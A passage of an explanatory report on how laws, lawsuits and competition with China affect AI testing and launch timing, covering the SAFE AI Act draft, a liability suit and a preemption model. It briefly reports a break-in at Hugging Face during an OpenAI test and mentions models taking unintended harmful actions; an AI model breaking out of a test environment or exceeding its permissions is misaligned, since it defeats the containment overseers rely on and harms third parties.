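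The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike evaluators a company invites, they wouldn't depend on its goodwill. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which would raise *L*. But most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. A developer that launches a model every two months would release nine in that time, and it might bring some launches forward to avoid the new rules.

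A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It would stop some launches instead of lengthening the tests before them.

Courts can raise *L* without a new law. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the court made a large award, every developer would have reason to expect carelessness to be expensive.

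However, the break-in happened during a test. If developers have to pay for accidents in testing, they may build more secure test environments, but they may also run fewer dangerous tests. A court could encourage more secure environments rather than fewer tests by penalizing OpenAI only if it failed to take reasonable precautions.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it delay a launch? |
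|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, within the EU, but developers of general-purpose models need no approval in advance |
| US executive order | Issued June 2, 2026 | Only if the developer volunteers |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only indirectly, through fines and publicity |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed | Only indirectly, through fines and publicity |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes, every advanced model would need approval |
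| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, if the regulator blocks a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, by blocking a model, and indirectly through liability |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed November 16, 2026 | Only indirectly, by raising the expected cost of harm |

The US government can already interrupt sales without any of these bills, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but a developer can't plan a longer test around an order it doesn't expect.

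### Whether delay hands the lead to China

A common objection is that rules slow only the developers that obey them, so the lead passes to China or to firms the rules don't cover. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a related argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote that forcing American companies to keep their models closed would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage without keeping the technology from China, which could steal it. He wanted American companies to work with the government towards a "sustainable first-mover advantage". Zuckerberg was defending open-weight models, not short tests, but a rule that held those models back for months would face the same objection.

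The preemption game partly supports the objection. If *k* is 0.6 and a rule makes only one of two equal firms freeze its model for a month before launching, the unregulated firm takes the lead. It earns about 0.31 and the regulated firm 0.24, whereas each would have earned 0.248 without the rule.

But the unregulated firm also faces less pressure from its rival, so it can wait longer. It launches at about 3.0 months instead of 2.0, with a quality of 60% instead of 46%. Under the rule, the regulated firm loses the lead, but the first launch is safer. This calculation counts only profits, however. People who worry about China mostly fear that it will gain military or political power, and they may not think a safer first launch is worth letting a Chinese company take the lead.

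A rule can reduce the problem by covering every model sold in a country, wherever its developer is based. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would then have to pass the same test as OpenAI. This works for models that customers reach through the developer's own service, but regulators can't easily stop people from downloading an open-weight model released abroad. Qi warns that firms may also launch earlier in countries without the rule.

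Since August 2023, developers in China have had to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Qi describes this as the only working system of compulsory approval before release. Chinese reviewers may look for different dangers from those that worry American regulators.

An early American launch can also help Chinese developers catch up. Many train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a technique called distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that one US official considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A developer that tests its newest model for another month before a public launch also delays imitators' access to it by a month.

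How much of a lead a rule uses up depends on what it delays. As with voluntary pacing, longer tests use up a fixed few weeks, while a limit on training uses up more of the lead every month. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause in development than against a minimum testing window. Choi and colleagues think pauses that might make a country lose its lead may require an agreement between the United States and China, as nuclear weapons did.
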